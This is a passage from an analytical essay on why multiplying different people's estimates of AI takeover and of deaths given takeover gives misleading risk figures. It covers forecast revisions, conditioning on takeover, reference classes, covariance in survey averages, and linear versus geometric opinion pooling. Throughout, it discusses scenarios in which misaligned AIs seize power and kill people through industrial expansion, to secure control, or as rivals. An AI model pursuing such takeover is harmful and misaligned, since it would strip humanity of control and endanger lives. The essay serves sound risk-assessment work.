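Government action could make a much larger difference. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's 2026 update that his forecasts mostly, or probably, ignore aggressive policies to slow AI down, and that this may be a mistake. The AI Futures Project publishes the model that Shlegeris pointed to for his views on timing. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about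 this and some were explicitly assuming there would be none. They now forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

That is a clear and useful convention, but someone who borrows the dates has to remember it. Suppose a reader uses them to arrive at a 35% chance of takeover within ten years. If the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that governments slow AI down substantially, and that the risk would then be 10%, the overall chance of takeover is

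0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 27.5%.

Multiplying by Greenblatt's 25% then gives 6.9% instead of 8.75%, before any correction for delays. The lower number might still be wrong, since a slowdown could also change which takeovers happen and how deadly they are. Shlegeris did not say whether his 35% allowed for a slowdown. An unconditional forecast should, but the AI Futures Project's experience suggests that even professional forecasters can leave this unspecified.

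Researchers often find conditional estimates more useful, which makes sense for someone deciding what to work on. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* describes constantly thinking about how risky things would be in different circumstances, such as if AIs scheme against their developers or if a responsible company has a three-year lead. But each of those estimates applies to one possible situation, and a reader who wants an overall risk has to weight them all by how likely the situations are. Multiplying the number for scheming AIs by a fatality estimate would give the risk in only one of the worst cases.

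### Estimates of different ages

Forecasters have been changing their minds quickly, and people keep citing an estimate after its author has dropped the beliefs behind it. The following table shows revisions from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt's 2026 update, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

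| Forecaster and date of revision | What the forecast is for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% | a bit below 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median date for an automated coder | late 2029 | mid 2028 |
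| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Median date for an automated coder | early 2032 | mid 2030 |

In 2025 Greenblatt expected larger jumps than he saw, and GPT-5 did not provide one. By the following spring, several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI systems complete programming jobs that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier by more than a year within about three months. Greenblatt calls his guesses pretty unstable and says he moved toward longer timelines again in the week before he published.

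Greenblatt wrote the essay on fatalities in September 2025, a month after the first of these revisions. Shlegeris linked to it in 2026, but its 25% dates from when Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 about half the probability he gives it in the 2026 update.

That matters because a probability of extinction given takeover is an average over the dates at which takeover might happen:

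P(F | T) = sum over t of P(takeover in year t | T) × P(F | takeover in year t).

If the author comes to expect earlier takeovers, those takeovers get more weight, so the average chance of extinction can change even though the author's opinion of any particular takeover has stayed the same. For example, suppose someone thinks a takeover before 2032 would have a 40% chance of causing extinction and a later one a 20% chance. If a quarter of the possible takeovers are early, the average is 25%. If half are early, the average is 30%. Multiplying by Shlegeris's 35% then gives 10.5% instead of 8.75%.

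It is hard to tell whether Greenblatt's own figure should go up or down. Redwood Research's essay contains an argument that weaker AIs are more likely to kill a large fraction of people, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover otherwise. If an early takeover means a takeover by weaker AIs, shorter timelines should raise the death toll. But Greenblatt also thinks that shorter timelines tend to go with faster progress afterwards, in which case the AIs that take over might be very powerful even at an early date. He may have considered all this and still stand by 25%, but we would have to ask him to know.

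The same problem can arise when both factors come from one person. Greenblatt's own takeover estimate dates from 2026 and his 25% from 2025, and his timelines changed a lot in between. The chain rule holds only within one set of beliefs, so it doesn't apply across estimates a person made before and after changing their mind.

Unconditional estimates go out of date because they include the chance that the technology arrives in time. Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of a 25% chance of takeover by 2100 rested on an 81% chance of transformative AI by then. If someone today accepts the group's 31% for takeover given transformative AI, but thinks such AI is 97% likely by 2100, the chance of takeover becomes 30%. Reusing the 25% would also mean reusing the group's 2022 estimate of whether the AI would arrive by 2100.

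## Why a fatality estimate depends on how its author pictures takeover

Two people can agree on definitions, deadlines and background assumptions and still have estimates that shouldn't be multiplied together. Someone who estimates fatalities given a takeover is averaging over only the worlds where a takeover happens. There probably won't be a takeover if it is easy to make AI systems do what people intend, so the estimator is mostly picturing worlds where that was hard. In those worlds, the AIs may also have less reason to spare anyone.

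Call each way that AI could turn out a world, w. Then

P(F | T) = sum over w of P(w | T) × P(F | T and w),

where the weight of each world is

P(w | T) = P(w) × P(T | w) / P(T).

Assuming that a takeover happens gives more weight to worlds where takeover is more likely than average. If the worlds differ only in the date of the takeover, the calculation is the same as the one for how shorter timelines could raise Greenblatt's 25%.

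### Agreement about every world

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two travelers with different memories of late trains, think AI could turn out in only two ways. In the hard world, takeover has an 80% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 90% chance of killing everyone. In the mild world, those chances are 10% and 20%. Ana and Ben agree on all four numbers and disagree only about which world they live in. Ana gives the hard world a 50% chance, and Ben gives it 5%.

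| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hard world | 50% | 5% |
| Takeover | 45% | 13.5% |
| Hard world, given takeover | 89% | 30% |
| Everyone dies, given takeover | 82% | 41% |
| Takeover happens and everyone dies | 37% | 5.5% |

Ana's probability of takeover, for example, is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 45%. Of those 45 points, 40 come from the hard world, so a takeover would make her 89% sure that she lives in it. Ben would still think the mild world more likely after a takeover.

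Multiplying Ana's 45% by Ben's 41% gives 18%, and multiplying Ben's 13.5% by Ana's 82% gives 11%. Neither of them believes either number. The 18% is about half of the 37% that Ana's own two estimates give, and more than three times the 5.5% that Ben's give.

In the train example, the products fell outside the range of the two people's beliefs. Here they fall inside it, because the hard world makes both takeover and death more likely. Each product is an arbitrary compromise, though falling inside the range may make it look sensible. Somebody who gave the hard world a 23% chance would arrive at 18%, and somebody who gave it 13% would arrive at 11%. A reader ends up with one or the other depending only on whose takeover estimate they happened to pick.

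Ben could agree with every sentence of Ana's essay about what would happen in each world. Likewise, Shlegeris could agree with Greenblatt's essay without sharing the 25% estimate, if he and Greenblatt expect different kinds of takeover.

### How Greenblatt gets to 25% and 50%

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover might kill people. The largest is industrial expansion. Greenblatt expects that AIs with all the power, or their successors, would build industry on an enormous scale. If they had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, perhaps because the oceans boiled or because the AIs took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive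 might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them.

The AIs might have such a motive because they care about people a little, or because someone else would reward them for it. The reward could come from aliens they meet later, or through acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at around 20%. It might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, if they were locked in an industrial race with each other, or if they simply never got around to such a tiny priority. So the chance that a slight motive exists and suffices is

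0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

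He is less sure how many people would die in the takeover itself, which could kill most people or almost no one. AIs might kill people to make success more certain or to keep power afterwards, and failed attempts could also kill many. But sparing people might help the AIs keep human allies for a while.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people on average |
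| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not | about 25% of people on average, under the same condition |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Adding up the chances of extinction gives

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.04 = 23%,

close to the 25% in the essay. Greenblatt then estimates that about 35% of people would die in the takeovers that don't cause extinction, which brings the expected share of deaths to around 50%.

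These inputs have changed a good deal. In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, in that case, it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction 33%. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, he was more pessimistic again, putting the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at maybe 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction at maybe 25%. He said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change. If the other two causes stay as they were, the same sum now gives 33% instead of 23%. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% gives 11.5%, instead of the 8.75% from the forum exchange.

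### Traits that affect both numbers

Several factors that make a takeover deadly also affect whether it happens. For example, very impatient AIs might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay to spare people. But Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, because impatient AIs would care less about gains that arrive late and would be readier to accept a deal from humans.

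When a trait of the AI makes takeover more likely but death given takeover less likely, multiplying one person's estimate by another's can again give a result outside the range of what people believe. Suppose patient AIs take over 50% of the time and then kill everyone 20% of the time, while for impatient AIs the numbers are 10% and 80%. Gita thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so her probability of takeover is 30%, her probability of death given takeover is also 30%, and her joint probability is 9%. Hugo gives impatient AIs only a 10% chance, so his figures are 46%, 21% and 9.8%. Gita and Hugo nearly agree on the overall danger, but multiplying Hugo's 46% by Gita's 30% gives 14%, and multiplying Gita's 30% by Hugo's 21% gives 6%.

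Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, but their takeover attempts would presumably also fail more often. A reader who combines a high probability of takeover from someone who expects overwhelmingly powerful AIs with a high death rate from someone who expects barely sufficient ones is assuming that the same AIs are both overwhelmingly powerful and barely able to take over.

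Kindness matters most, because Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AIs have some motive to spare people. One reader of the essay accepted the basic argument but put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader saw only about a 1% chance that training would make AIs care about humans in the right way. That would require developers to do many things very well, and developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover. If the chance of a slight motive is 12% instead of 85%, and there is a 15% chance that the motive isn't enough, Greenblatt's method gives a roughly 90% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people.

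This objection is about what the word "given" does. Suppose there is an even chance that AIs end up caring slightly about people, and that takeover is 20% likely if they do and 60% likely if they don't. Then the chance that they care, given a takeover, is

0.50 × 0.20 / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60) = 25%.

Someone who estimated how often AIs in general would be kind, and used that number for AIs that had taken over, would be far too optimistic.

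Greenblatt answers similar objections by arguing that slight kindness doesn't take much skill. He thinks AIs are reasonably likely to pick up a small preference for respecting the wishes of existing beings even if companies do no more alignment work than is commercially useful, and he notes that humans have such a preference. If he is right, this kindness is common whether or not AIs take over, so assuming a takeover makes it only slightly less likely. Another commenter replied that alignment should then be fairly easy, since developers would only have to amplify kindness that was already there. Anyone convinced by Greenblatt's view may therefore have a reason to lower their probability of takeover as well. They wouldn't have to lower it, because AIs could be kind enough to spend a billionth of their resources on people and still want the rest for themselves.

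The AIs' possible motives for saving people are also linked. In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs themselves care enough about people to save them at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them a sufficient reason at about 75%, provided that they care about such trade and nobody offers them more for something else. If those two conditions held and the motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. But Greenblatt agreed that the motives are correlated, since both depend on how readily intelligent beings come to care about others. If the AIs cared only in cases where trade would have saved people anyway, that chance would be 75%.

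### The case for near-certain death

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that rushing to build superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their piece *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the book's title does not claim complete certainty, but calls this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They don't think an AI would spare people just because doing so took few resources. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, which is very little for an AI that can harvest a star. But just as most humans could easily feed the nearest anthill and don't, an AI would use 800 gigawatts to keep people alive only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the energy.

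Yudkowsky uses a money analogy to make the same argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to leave us that much is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he would say no. Offering him something in return would help only if he couldn't get it more cheaply elsewhere.

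They also doubt that a little human-like caring would save anyone. An AI might want to preserve people but change them first, much as humans who love nature might still remove its parasites. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists many other ways caring could go wrong. It also supports the link between kindness and takeover, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI nearly all human values would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished.

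In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that even an AI with no interest in people would have a further reason to get rid of them. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. He also compared people to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car and which are still around because some humans like them.

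Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He estimated that an AI could gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on minor goals, including respect for gods that most people don't believe in. He thought deaths were more likely to result from a war between AIs, a takeover by weak AIs, or AIs with unusual preferences than from an AI that literally didn't care about humans. In a war, being a few days faster could decide who wins, so the combatants might not risk even a small delay.

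Soares answered that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that his disagreement with Christiano came from different beliefs about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. The cause of mass death that Christiano considers most likely requires several powerful AIs of similar strength, while Soares expects one AI to pull ahead quickly. Whether a single AI can do that also affects the chance of a takeover, so a reader who adopts Christiano's 50% also takes on some of his views about takeover.

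### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who wrote about the discussion that Greenblatt's essay started, expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. His forecast for superintelligence as a whole has three parts:

- 29% for extinction, or a tiny number of survivors in something like a zoo
- 8% for the death of between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for the death of fewer than 1%

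He doesn't show how he gets from these to 89%, but he may have assumed that half of all people die on average in the middle group. The expected share of people killed is then 29% plus 4%, or 33%, and dividing by the 37% chance of the two deadly groups gives 89%. So he seems to count an outcome as a takeover only if it kills more than 1% of people. If 10 of the other 63 percentage points were takeovers in which hardly anyone died, the death rate given takeover would be 33 / 47, or 70%, even though his forecast of what happens to humanity would be the same.

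Levin expects few outcomes in which a middling share of people die, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind killing them afterwards. Levin also thinks that hospitals, armies and supply chains would limit deaths until they failed, after which deaths would rise sharply. Linch, commenting on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), similarly finds a death rate below 5% or above 95% more plausible than one around 35%.

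In the same thread, the philosopher William MacAskill says that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a better than even chance, maybe 80% or more, of continuing past 2100. Like Greenblatt, he relies on how little it would take to keep people alive. He also thinks people would feel pretty fine about most of the ways AI might disempower them, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this.

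Levin appears to put the chance of takeover at 37%, and MacAskill puts the chance of extinction, if takeover happens, at 20% or less. Multiplying these gives at most about 7% for extinction, but Levin gives 29% to extinction or something close to it. Almost all the takeovers Levin counts are massacres, while much of what MacAskill has in mind is a change that most people would accept. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to how far they disagree about any particular kind of takeover.

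### Reference classes

Some researchers try to avoid this dependence on imagined worlds by starting from a reference class, a set of past events whose frequency can serve as a first guess. In *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AI and used them to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that AI comes to control. Depending on how he averages the classes, his estimates range from about 0.03% to 4% for extinction and from about 16% to 26% for AI control. He calls the work rough and doesn't recommend treating the numbers as final, but he thinks they show that the expected degree of AI control is well above the chance of extinction.

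That gap depends heavily on the classes. These are his weighted averages for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives:

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Governments and companies | no estimate | 20% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0.005% | no estimate |
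| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | no estimate |

The control and extinction estimates are about the same when the reference class is species. Most of the overall gap between them comes from reference classes that bear on only one of the two outcomes, and from the class of AI systems so far. For that class, the control estimate is extrapolated from how much work machines could do, and the extinction estimate is extrapolated from reported accidents.

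Dividing the higher average for extinction, about 3.8%, by the lower average for control, about 15.7%, gives 24%. This is close to Greenblatt's 25% by coincidence, so it doesn't independently support that estimate. Dividing the low average for extinction by the high one for control gives about 0.1%, and the same division for species alone gives 112%, which can't be a probability. The control figures are mostly shares of resources, so an AI that is certain to control 16% of the economy gets the same score as an AI with a 16% chance of controlling everything, even though only the second might take over.

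Estimates can be multiplied within one class. After humans spread around the world, about half of all very large animal species died out. There are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has caused an extinction. So he divides the 50% by eight to get 6.25%, which amounts to a one-in-eight chance that a new intelligent species becomes dominant, times a 50% chance that an animal species then dies out. These two factors can be multiplied because both describe the arrival of humans. He also tries dividing by all 450 or so primate species, which gives 0.11%, so even within one class the answer depends on which species count as comparable.

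Taking the factors from different classes breaks this connection. Suppose a reader uses the 20% for governments and companies as the chance of takeover and the 50% for large animals as the chance of death, and multiplies them to get 10%. Governments control resources by taxing and employing people, so they need those people alive, whereas humans hunted mammoths for food. The 10% would therefore describe a takeover by something that gains power as governments do but kills people as humans killed mammoths. Using 6.25% instead of 50% would also count the chance of takeover twice, because the division by eight already accounts for it.

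Comparisons with human conflict have the same problem. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and AIs wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that some countries get most of their wealth from minerals and need very few of their citizens, yet coups there are still surprisingly bloodless. Another commenter thought that foreign sanctions explain some of that restraint and that an AI wouldn't have to worry about them. In the discussion of Soares's post, someone else argued that rival AIs could disempower humanity together, since the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples. Combining that argument with the death rate from coups would assume that invaders treat a country as carefully as officers who plan to govern it.

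Levin mentions genocides, in which an army often protects civilians until it loses and massacres begin. Genocides may be a good guide to what happens when a much stronger enemy wants people dead. But Greenblatt gives only an 8% chance that a wish to kill or alter people leads to many deaths, so for him genocide is a model for a small minority of takeovers.

Levin also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. The great majority of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill at least one person kill everyone on board. A reader who thinks of takeover as an accident of any kind would therefore expect few deaths, while one who thinks of it as a fatal accident would expect about a 50% chance that everyone dies. Multiplying the frequency of all accidents by the death rate in fatal ones would greatly overstate the danger of flying.

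## What averaging across people does to a product

Someone who doesn't want to depend on one person's takeover estimate and another's fatality estimate might use a survey that asks everyone both questions. Multiplying the average answers to the two questions can still give a result far from the average risk that the respondents believe in.

Suppose Ines and Jonas form one panel, and Kira and Leo form another.

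| | Takeover | Everyone dies, given takeover | Takeover happens and everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Jonas | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| **Average of Ines and Jonas** | 32.5% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Kira | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Leo | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| **Average of Kira and Leo** | 32.5% | 50% | 8% |

Multiplying the averages gives 32.5% × 50% = 16.25% for both panels. That is too low for Ines and Jonas, whose average joint probability is 24.5%, and about double the correct figure for Kira and Leo, which is 8%.

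### The covariance between the answers

Write p for a person's probability of takeover and q for the same person's probability of death given takeover. Then

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance measures whether people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the other. It is each person's distance from the average on takeover times their distance from the average on death, averaged over the panel. Ines is 27.5 points above average on takeover and 30 points above on death, and Jonas is equally far below on both. Each pair of distances multiplies to +0.0825, so the covariance is 8.25 percentage points and the average product is 16.25 + 8.25 = 24.5%. Kira and Leo are each above average on one question and below on the other, so their covariance is −8.25 points and their average product is 16.25 − 8.25 = 8%.

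The error arises because multiplying two averages is the same as pairing every takeover estimate with every death estimate and averaging all the products. For Ines and Jonas, the four products are 48%, 12%, 4% and 1%, which average 16.25%, but only the 48% and the 1% are views that either of them holds. On a panel of 20 people, 380 of the 400 pairings combine one person's takeover estimate with another's death estimate, and the proportion of these mixed pairings rises as the panel grows.

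The covariance is likely to be positive if some people are generally more pessimistic than others. For example, Ana and Ben disagreed only about whether they live in the hard world or the mild one. Their average estimates multiply to 18%, but their average joint probability is 21%, because the hard world raises both the chance of takeover and the chance of death.

The covariance is likely to be negative if people define takeover differently, since a broader definition goes with a higher probability of takeover and a lower death rate. Carla used a broad definition and Dev a narrow one. The product of their average estimates is 11.4%, and their average joint probability is 10.75%. Adding the covariance to the product gives 10.75%, but this doesn't really help, because that figure averages Carla's chance of a fatal takeover of any kind with Dev's chance of a fatal violent one. Both would say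 11.5% if asked for the chance of a fatal takeover of any kind.

A real panel probably contains both pessimists and people with broad definitions, so the two effects may partly cancel. If the covariance were near zero, the product of the averages would be about right, but that wouldn't show that the panel members meant the same thing by "takeover".

### The conditional probability that an average implies

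A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of several people's probabilities. If we treat the equal-weight pool of Ines and Jonas as one set of beliefs, it has to obey the chain rule, so its probability of death given takeover must be 24.5 / 32.5, or 75%. The plain average of their two conditional probabilities is 50%. For Kira and Leo's pool, the same calculation gives 8 / 32.5, or 25%.

In general, if w is the weight a reader gives each person, the chain rule gives

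pooled P(F | T) = sum of [w × P(T) × P(F | T)] / sum of [w × P(T)],

with both sums running over the panel. So the pool weights each person's conditional probability by that person's probability of takeover. Ines gets 60 / 65 of the weight, or 92%, and Jonas gets 8%.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), credit this result to Howard Raiffa and defend it with an example about horse racing. Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better track record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. Similarly, if a takeover happened, Ines would have a better track record than Jonas, so Ines's opinion should then count for more.

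Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives a starker case. Alice assigns 90% to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. If they learn there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain it is mild and Bob remains certain it is severe, so averaging their new opinions makes the two equally likely. Averaging their original opinions and then updating on the outbreak gives a mild one only 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, because Alice had thought an outbreak improbable.

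This is convincing where a high probability reflects better insight into the same event. It is much less convincing for Carla and Dev, because Carla's conditional probability would get more weight than Dev's just for counting more things as takeovers. Someone who has studied fatalities closely but thinks takeover has a 1% chance would also have little influence on the fatality estimate, even though a reader might have put them on the panel for that expertise. The reader could reasonably give the expert more weight on that question, but multiplying the result by the panel's average probability of takeover would no longer give the panel's average joint probability.

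### What the theorems say

Two known results about linear pools follow from the covariance. If a reader gives one person weight w and the other 1 − w, the covariance between their answers is

w × (1 − w) × (difference on the first question) × (difference on the second question).

This is zero only if one person gets all the weight or the two agree on at least one of the questions. Elkin and Pettigrew set out a theorem by Albert Madansky that has the same conditions. In all other cases, linear pooling does not commute with conditioning, which means that averaging two people's beliefs and then assuming an event has happened gives a different answer from assuming the event first and then averaging.

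A linear pool also fails to preserve independence. Two people may both consider a pair of events independent, but their average will usually make the events look related. Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, use a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 10% and 50%. Somebody who says 10% gives two heads in a row a 1% chance, and somebody who says 50% gives it 25%. Those two estimates average 13%. But the average chance of a single head is 30%, which would make two in a row 9% likely if the tosses were independent.

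The extra four points make sense if one of the two people is right. A head on the first toss would then be evidence for the 50% estimate, making a second head more likely. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct a pair of bets that look fair at the averaged odds. Someone who accepts both breaks even on average if the true chance of heads is exactly 10% or 50%, but loses on average if it is anywhere in between. The average loss is largest, at $10, when the chance is 30%.

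Another defect of averaging each conditional probability separately is that the answer depends on the order of the questions. In an example from Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (1999), two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%, and give a second event, if the first happens, 40% and 80%. The averages multiply to 50% × 60% = 30%. If the same two people, with the same beliefs, consider the second event first, their averages are 63% for that event and 53% for the other event given that one, which multiply to 33%. The average of their own joint probabilities is 36%. An AI survey that asked for the chance that everyone dies, and then for the chance that a takeover had happened if everyone did die, could therefore produce a different risk from Ines and Jonas's questions. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule for combining each conditional separately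 has this defect unless it sometimes overrides unanimous opinions or always copies one person.

### Geometric pooling

The main alternative is to average geometrically. For two people, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possible outcome and taking the square root. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018) explains that these results generally don't add up to 100%, so the last step is to rescale them until they do. For a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

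| | No takeover | Takeover, not everyone dies | Takeover, everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| Jonas | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Linear pool | 67.5% | 8% | 24.5% |
| Geometric pool | 81.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

Geometric pooling does commute with conditioning. The geometric pool in the table makes death 50% likely given takeover, and pooling Ines's 80% and Jonas's 20% directly also gives 50%. Some theorists consider this a strong point in its favor. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) extends betting arguments about individual beliefs to groups and concludes that a group should update by conditioning, which restricts how it can combine its members' opinions. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling matches what a person would conclude by treating other people's opinions as evidence. With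 a shared starting point and standard assumptions, linear pooling can match that conclusion only in trivial cases.

Geometric pooling has considerable drawbacks, though. Its result depends on how finely the reader divides up the outcomes. Pooling Ines's and Jonas's answers about takeover alone gives 21.9%, but in the three-column table the pooled chance of takeover is 18.4%. Multiplying 21.9% by 50% gives 11% instead of the table's 9.2%, so someone who pools the two factors separately can still get the product wrong. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both think there is a 50% chance of no rain and disagree only about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Their geometric pool puts the chance of no rain at 52%, which neither of them believes.

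In geometric pooling, one person who assigns an outcome zero probability forces the pooled probability to zero. Pennock and Wellman note that geometric pooling preserves independence when there are just two events, but generally not when a third event depends on both.

Without the rescaling, geometric means do multiply correctly. The geometric mean of Ines's and Jonas's takeover estimates is 17.3%, and that of their death estimates is 40%. Their product is 6.9%, which is also the geometric mean of 48% and 1%. Kira and Leo get 6.9% as well, since rearranging the pairs doesn't change the product of all four numbers. But for Ines and Jonas, the same averaging gives a 72% chance that this outcome doesn't happen, and since 6.9% and 72% don't add up to 100%, the 6.9% is not a probability.

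No rule is free of such problems. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a rule which produces a single set of probabilities can't satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- It keeps any probability that everyone agrees on.
- It works out each event's probability only from what people think of that event.
- It commutes with conditioning.
- It doesn't simply adopt one person's view.

### Medians

Survey organizers often report the median, the middle answer, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. Medians don't obey the chain rule either, and they have no correction term like the covariance.

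Suppose three people give takeover probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and death probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, in the same order. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But multiplying each person's two probabilities gives joint probabilities of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Three other people might give 90%, 30% and 20% for takeover, and 20%, 90% and 30% for death. Both medians are 30%, and their product is 9%, but the joint probabilities are 18%, 27% and 6%, with a median of 18%.

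The product of the medians equals the median of the products if everyone has the same rank on both questions, because the same person then gives the middle answer each time. A consistent divide between pessimists and optimists therefore distorts the product of arithmetic averages but not the product of medians.

Dividing medians is no safer than multiplying them. In Hadshar's figures, the AI experts' median was 12% for the death of more than 10% of humanity and 3% for a population below 5,000. Dividing 3% by 12% gives 25%, but this may not be the experts' median probability that the population would fall below 5,000 if more than 10% of humanity died, and it may not match any individual expert's probability either.

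### Aida and Bjorn

These differences grow quickly when an argument has more than two stages. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an EA Forum essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates used a survey based on Carlsmith's six stages. For each stage, Bates took the answer of a randomly chosen respondent, then multiplied the six answers, so a typical product combined several people's views. Bates repeated this thousands of times.

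A commenter objected with an example. Aida gives each of the six stages a 10% chance, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million, and Bjorn's is about 94%. If a reader trusts them equally, there are at least four ways to summarize their views:

| What is averaged | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aida's and Bjorn's own totals | 47% | 0.4% |
| Totals from all 64 ways of mixing their answers | 2.6% | 0.1% |

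Taking a geometric mean and splitting the argument into stages are separate choices, though the commenter treated them as similar when contrasting the 47% with the 0.4%. The 0.4% is the geometric mean of Aida's and Bjorn's own totals, so it involves no mixing of their stage answers. Mixing those answers lowers the arithmetic mean from 47% to 2.6%. Averaging the two answers at each stage and multiplying the results gives the same 2.6%, which is 0.545 to the sixth power.

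Most of the 64 mixtures give tiny products. If one answer comes from Aida, the product is below 10%, and if three do, it is just under 0.1%. More than half of the 2.6% comes from the mixture in which all six answers are Bjorn's.

The two geometric figures are also low because the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny numbers like Aida's one in a million. Bates thought 0.4% a better summary than 47% for this reason, since the arithmetic mean treats Aida's total as roughly 1%. It would still be about 47% if Aida's total were one in a trillion. But the geometric mean's sensitivity can be excessive. If Aida gave each stage 1% instead of 10%, the geometric mean of the odds would fall a thousandfold, to 0.0004%, although Bjorn would be just as confident as before.

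Another commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* argued for the arithmetic mean with a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you think these equally likely. Pressing a button pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing it gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, at which pressing would lose you money on average. This is a good argument if one of the two numbers is the true chance. The same commenter accepted geometric pooling for forecasts from different people, where each forecast may be a noisy estimate of the same underlying chance. Bates saw no principled reason to prefer either mean and wanted readers to look at the whole distribution instead.

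### Whether to keep each person's answers together

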